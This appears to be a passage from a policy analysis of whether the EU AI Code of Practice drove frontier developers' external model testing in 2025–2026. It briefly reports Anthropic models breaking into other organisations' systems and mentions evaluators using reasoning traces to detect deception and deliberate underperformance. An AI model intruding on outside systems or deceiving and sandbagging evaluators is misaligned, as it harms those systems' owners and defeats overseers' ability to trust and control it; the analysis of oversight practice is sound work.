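August 2025 is an awkward starting point for measuring the rules' effect, because developers had known since the Code's first draft that it might require independent testing. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes about ten months of drafting that involved every Western frontier developer, with more than ten workshops for model providers. A test in spring 2025 could therefore have been early preparation for the Code, but the tests of GPT-4 were too early for that, since they took place some twenty months before the first draft.

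The effect of the second date is no easier to isolate. Anthropic announced its "employee-like access" for METR in October 2026, about seven weeks after the AI Office sent letters asking how much access developers gave to outsiders. But Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Either the letters or the July disclosure could have prompted the announcement, and METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year by then.

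### Signatories against the rest

Of the six American and European developers that the Future of Life Institute compared, five had signed the Safety and Security chapter. Three of those five reported outside tests of that year's flagship models, and Meta, which had not signed, did too.

This seems to count against the EU explanation, but six companies are too few to settle much. The strongest evidence that the Code had an effect would have been all five signatories reporting tests and Meta reporting none. Even then, if signing made no difference and exactly one of the six companies reported none, that company would be Meta one time in six.

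Including the three Chinese developers makes the comparison more favorable to the Code. None of them signed, and none reported commissioning outside tests of its latest flagship, so three of the five signatories reported such tests, compared with one of the four other companies. But the Chinese developers also work under a different government and had no announced testing agreement with the American or British institute, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

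If Muse Spark has systemic risk and the extension for older models doesn't apply, Meta has the same duties under Article 55 as Google, and it must justify its methods without relying on the Code. Hiring well-known evaluators would be a sensible way to prepare for that. Meta's testing is evidence that the Code isn't the cause, but the Act could still partly explain it.

### Features that only the Code asks for

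The most useful evidence comes from testing that the Code requests and the other causes would not produce. Testing for harmful manipulation is the clearest example. Kodama and Chen's summary of the risks covered by SB 53 doesn't include harmful manipulation, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, covers only chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control.

The Code's signatories address manipulation more in their documents than in their outside tests. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers it, and Anthropic added it to the description of its compliance framework, but neither company reported outside tests for manipulation on a flagship model released that year. Google did, which is probably the best evidence that the Code changed what outsiders tested. It isn't conclusive, because Google also ran its own research on manipulation and may have wanted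 that research checked.

The Code's 20 business days for outside testing had even less visible effect. No developer disclosed giving outside evaluators that much time with a flagship model released that year. If developers had been adjusting their schedules to the Code, at least one would probably have advertised a four-week test.

The third feature, a written explanation of why the developer chose its evaluators, goes into the confidential Model Report, so outsiders can't tell from public evidence how many signatories have written a good one.

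Some of the year's newest outside work was of a kind the Code doesn't specifically require. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples of what they call frontier AI auditing. In August 2025 OpenAI had outsiders review its methods for estimating how dangerous its open model gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for harm. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the big laboratories could have run those experiments. In both cases the developer and its reviewers seem to have chosen a format that suited the problem.

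A company's wording can show which law it had in mind. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines loss of control partly as conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it. Kodama and Chen list the same four crimes in their summary of California's law. In its own framework, Meta promises to send "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from using its models internally, where appropriate, which resembles another duty in that law. But Meta also says there that its reports will describe the time and resources spent on evaluations and the access given to outside evaluators. The Code calls for signatories to give the AI Office much the same information. Meta might have got the idea from the Code, or from the evaluators and researchers who had been asking for such details for years.

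### What developers and evaluators said

OpenAI explained its outside testing at length in November 2025, more than three months after the EU duties began. It wrote that outsiders add rigour, protect against "self-confirmation" and build trust, but it did not mention EU law. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, had given similar reasons that August. It advised companies to consider how close a model is to a dangerous capability and whether they have the right experts in-house, and it excluded assessments of regulatory compliance from its report.

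Evaluators and their allies also described the practice as voluntary. Apollo Research (2026) wrote in May that several companies had "voluntarily" given outsiders access before release, and then discussed the Code separately. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) in January that "no one" was forcing companies to work with outside experts. That was too strong a claim about companies that had signed the Code, but it suggests that someone who knew the industry well didn't see the Code as the main pressure on it.

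These statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company gets more credit for a test it chose to run than for one it was required to run. OpenAI's explanations also varied with the audience. Its report for the Paris summit linked outside testing to earlier summits. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, which discusses national institutes and international standards, cited the company's testing partnership with CAISI. Two days before fines became possible in Europe, OpenAI presented the same kind of work as support for the EU's Code. All three explanations may be sincere, but they don't show what testing OpenAI would have cut if one of these reasons had disappeared.

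### Early investment, new labels or waiting

The case for early investment rests on how much the Code seemed to demand. Microsoft objected to the second draft's terms for evaluators in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which it would have had little reason to do if it already met them. CSET thought the final chapter went far beyond industry practice. CSET also wrongly told readers that signing brought a presumption of conformity, and a company that believed this would have had an extra reason to take the Code seriously. interface, a European think tank, argued that the Code could help create a market for outside assessment. Written preparation, at least, did start early. METR (2025) had a template for a Code-compliant Framework ready on 13 August, eleven days after the duties began, and had based an older version on the third draft.

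This evidence shows that companies expected the Code to be a burden, but not that it became one. The clearest increase in reported testing came from Meta, which didn't sign the Code, while the signatories' tests stayed short and mostly left out manipulation.

The second reading is that the year's main result was documents that described existing practice under new names. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which based its Frontier Governance Framework on its older Preparedness Framework. Many of the organisations that tested OpenAI's models in 2026 had also tested earlier ones before the duties began.

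Even if the rules only relabeled existing testing, a company that describes its outside testing to a regulator will find it harder to stop, because the regulator can ask why. The rules may therefore have prevented a decline. Outside tests are slow and sometimes embarrassing, and developers were releasing models quickly, so some might have dropped them without the Code. This is possible but hard to demonstrate, and the clearest public case of a retreat is xAI, which had signed the Code.

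The last reading is that a year without fines encouraged developers to wait. On 12 June 2026 the AI Office was still seeking advice on how independent and qualified evaluators should be. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) set a tentative date of 15 July for an online workshop, eighteen days before fines began. A developer that signed a long contract in 2025 risked finding that its evaluator didn't qualify. Christoph predicted in May that the Office's first choices would affect providers' investment in compliance for years, which gave cautious developers a reason to delay spending until those choices were known. The promise of leniency and the 2027 deadline for older models further reduced the risk of waiting.

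Yet four of the largest developers commissioned or accepted outside tests during the year, so they weren't putting off all outside testing until fines could begin. It is more plausible that they were putting off the steps they didn't take, such as giving evaluators longer access and having outsiders test for manipulation. If so, both should become more common in flagship releases after August 2026, though it would be hard to tell whether a change that soon came from the threat of fines or from the summer's incidents.

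Different readings can be true of different companies. OpenAI best fits the second reading. Meta fits the first if EU law influenced it at all. xAI and Mistral may fit the third, though their silence has other possible explanations.

### How much testing, and in what form

The EU rules explain little of the outside testing that is publicly known. Most of the large developers had started such testing before the duties took effect, the number of named evaluators did not rise consistently afterwards, and governments did some of the testing under separate agreements. Google's manipulation tests are the most plausible example of testing added because of the rules. The rules may also have affected the amount of testing in ways the public can't see, either because the Code kept developers from cutting tests or because developers reported extra tests only to the AI Office.

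The Code's effect on access terms also looks small. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most evaluators still had only ordinary black-box access, under confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely saw. Some access did improve. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that METR and Apollo have been able to use its models' reasoning traces since GPT-5. But OpenAI had probably arranged much of the GPT-5 testing before the duties began, and it gave a technical reason for sharing the traces, that they help evaluators detect deception and deliberate underperformance.

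Reporting to a regulator is different, because a signatory's Model Report must cover how outsiders' work affected a release decision and what access they received. No voluntary promise or testing agreement described here requires this, so if developers now write these accounts, the Code is almost certainly the reason. EU law isn't the only reason developers now explain themselves to officials, though, since California requires published frameworks and summaries of the risks from internal use.

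Before the Code, a developer that tested a model entirely in-house did not have to explain why. A signatory now has to justify that choice to the AI Office under one of the two exemptions. This requirement may not lead to any more outside tests, but it makes skipping them more work. The Office could measure the effect by counting the Model Reports that rely on each exemption, and it could publish the totals without naming any company.
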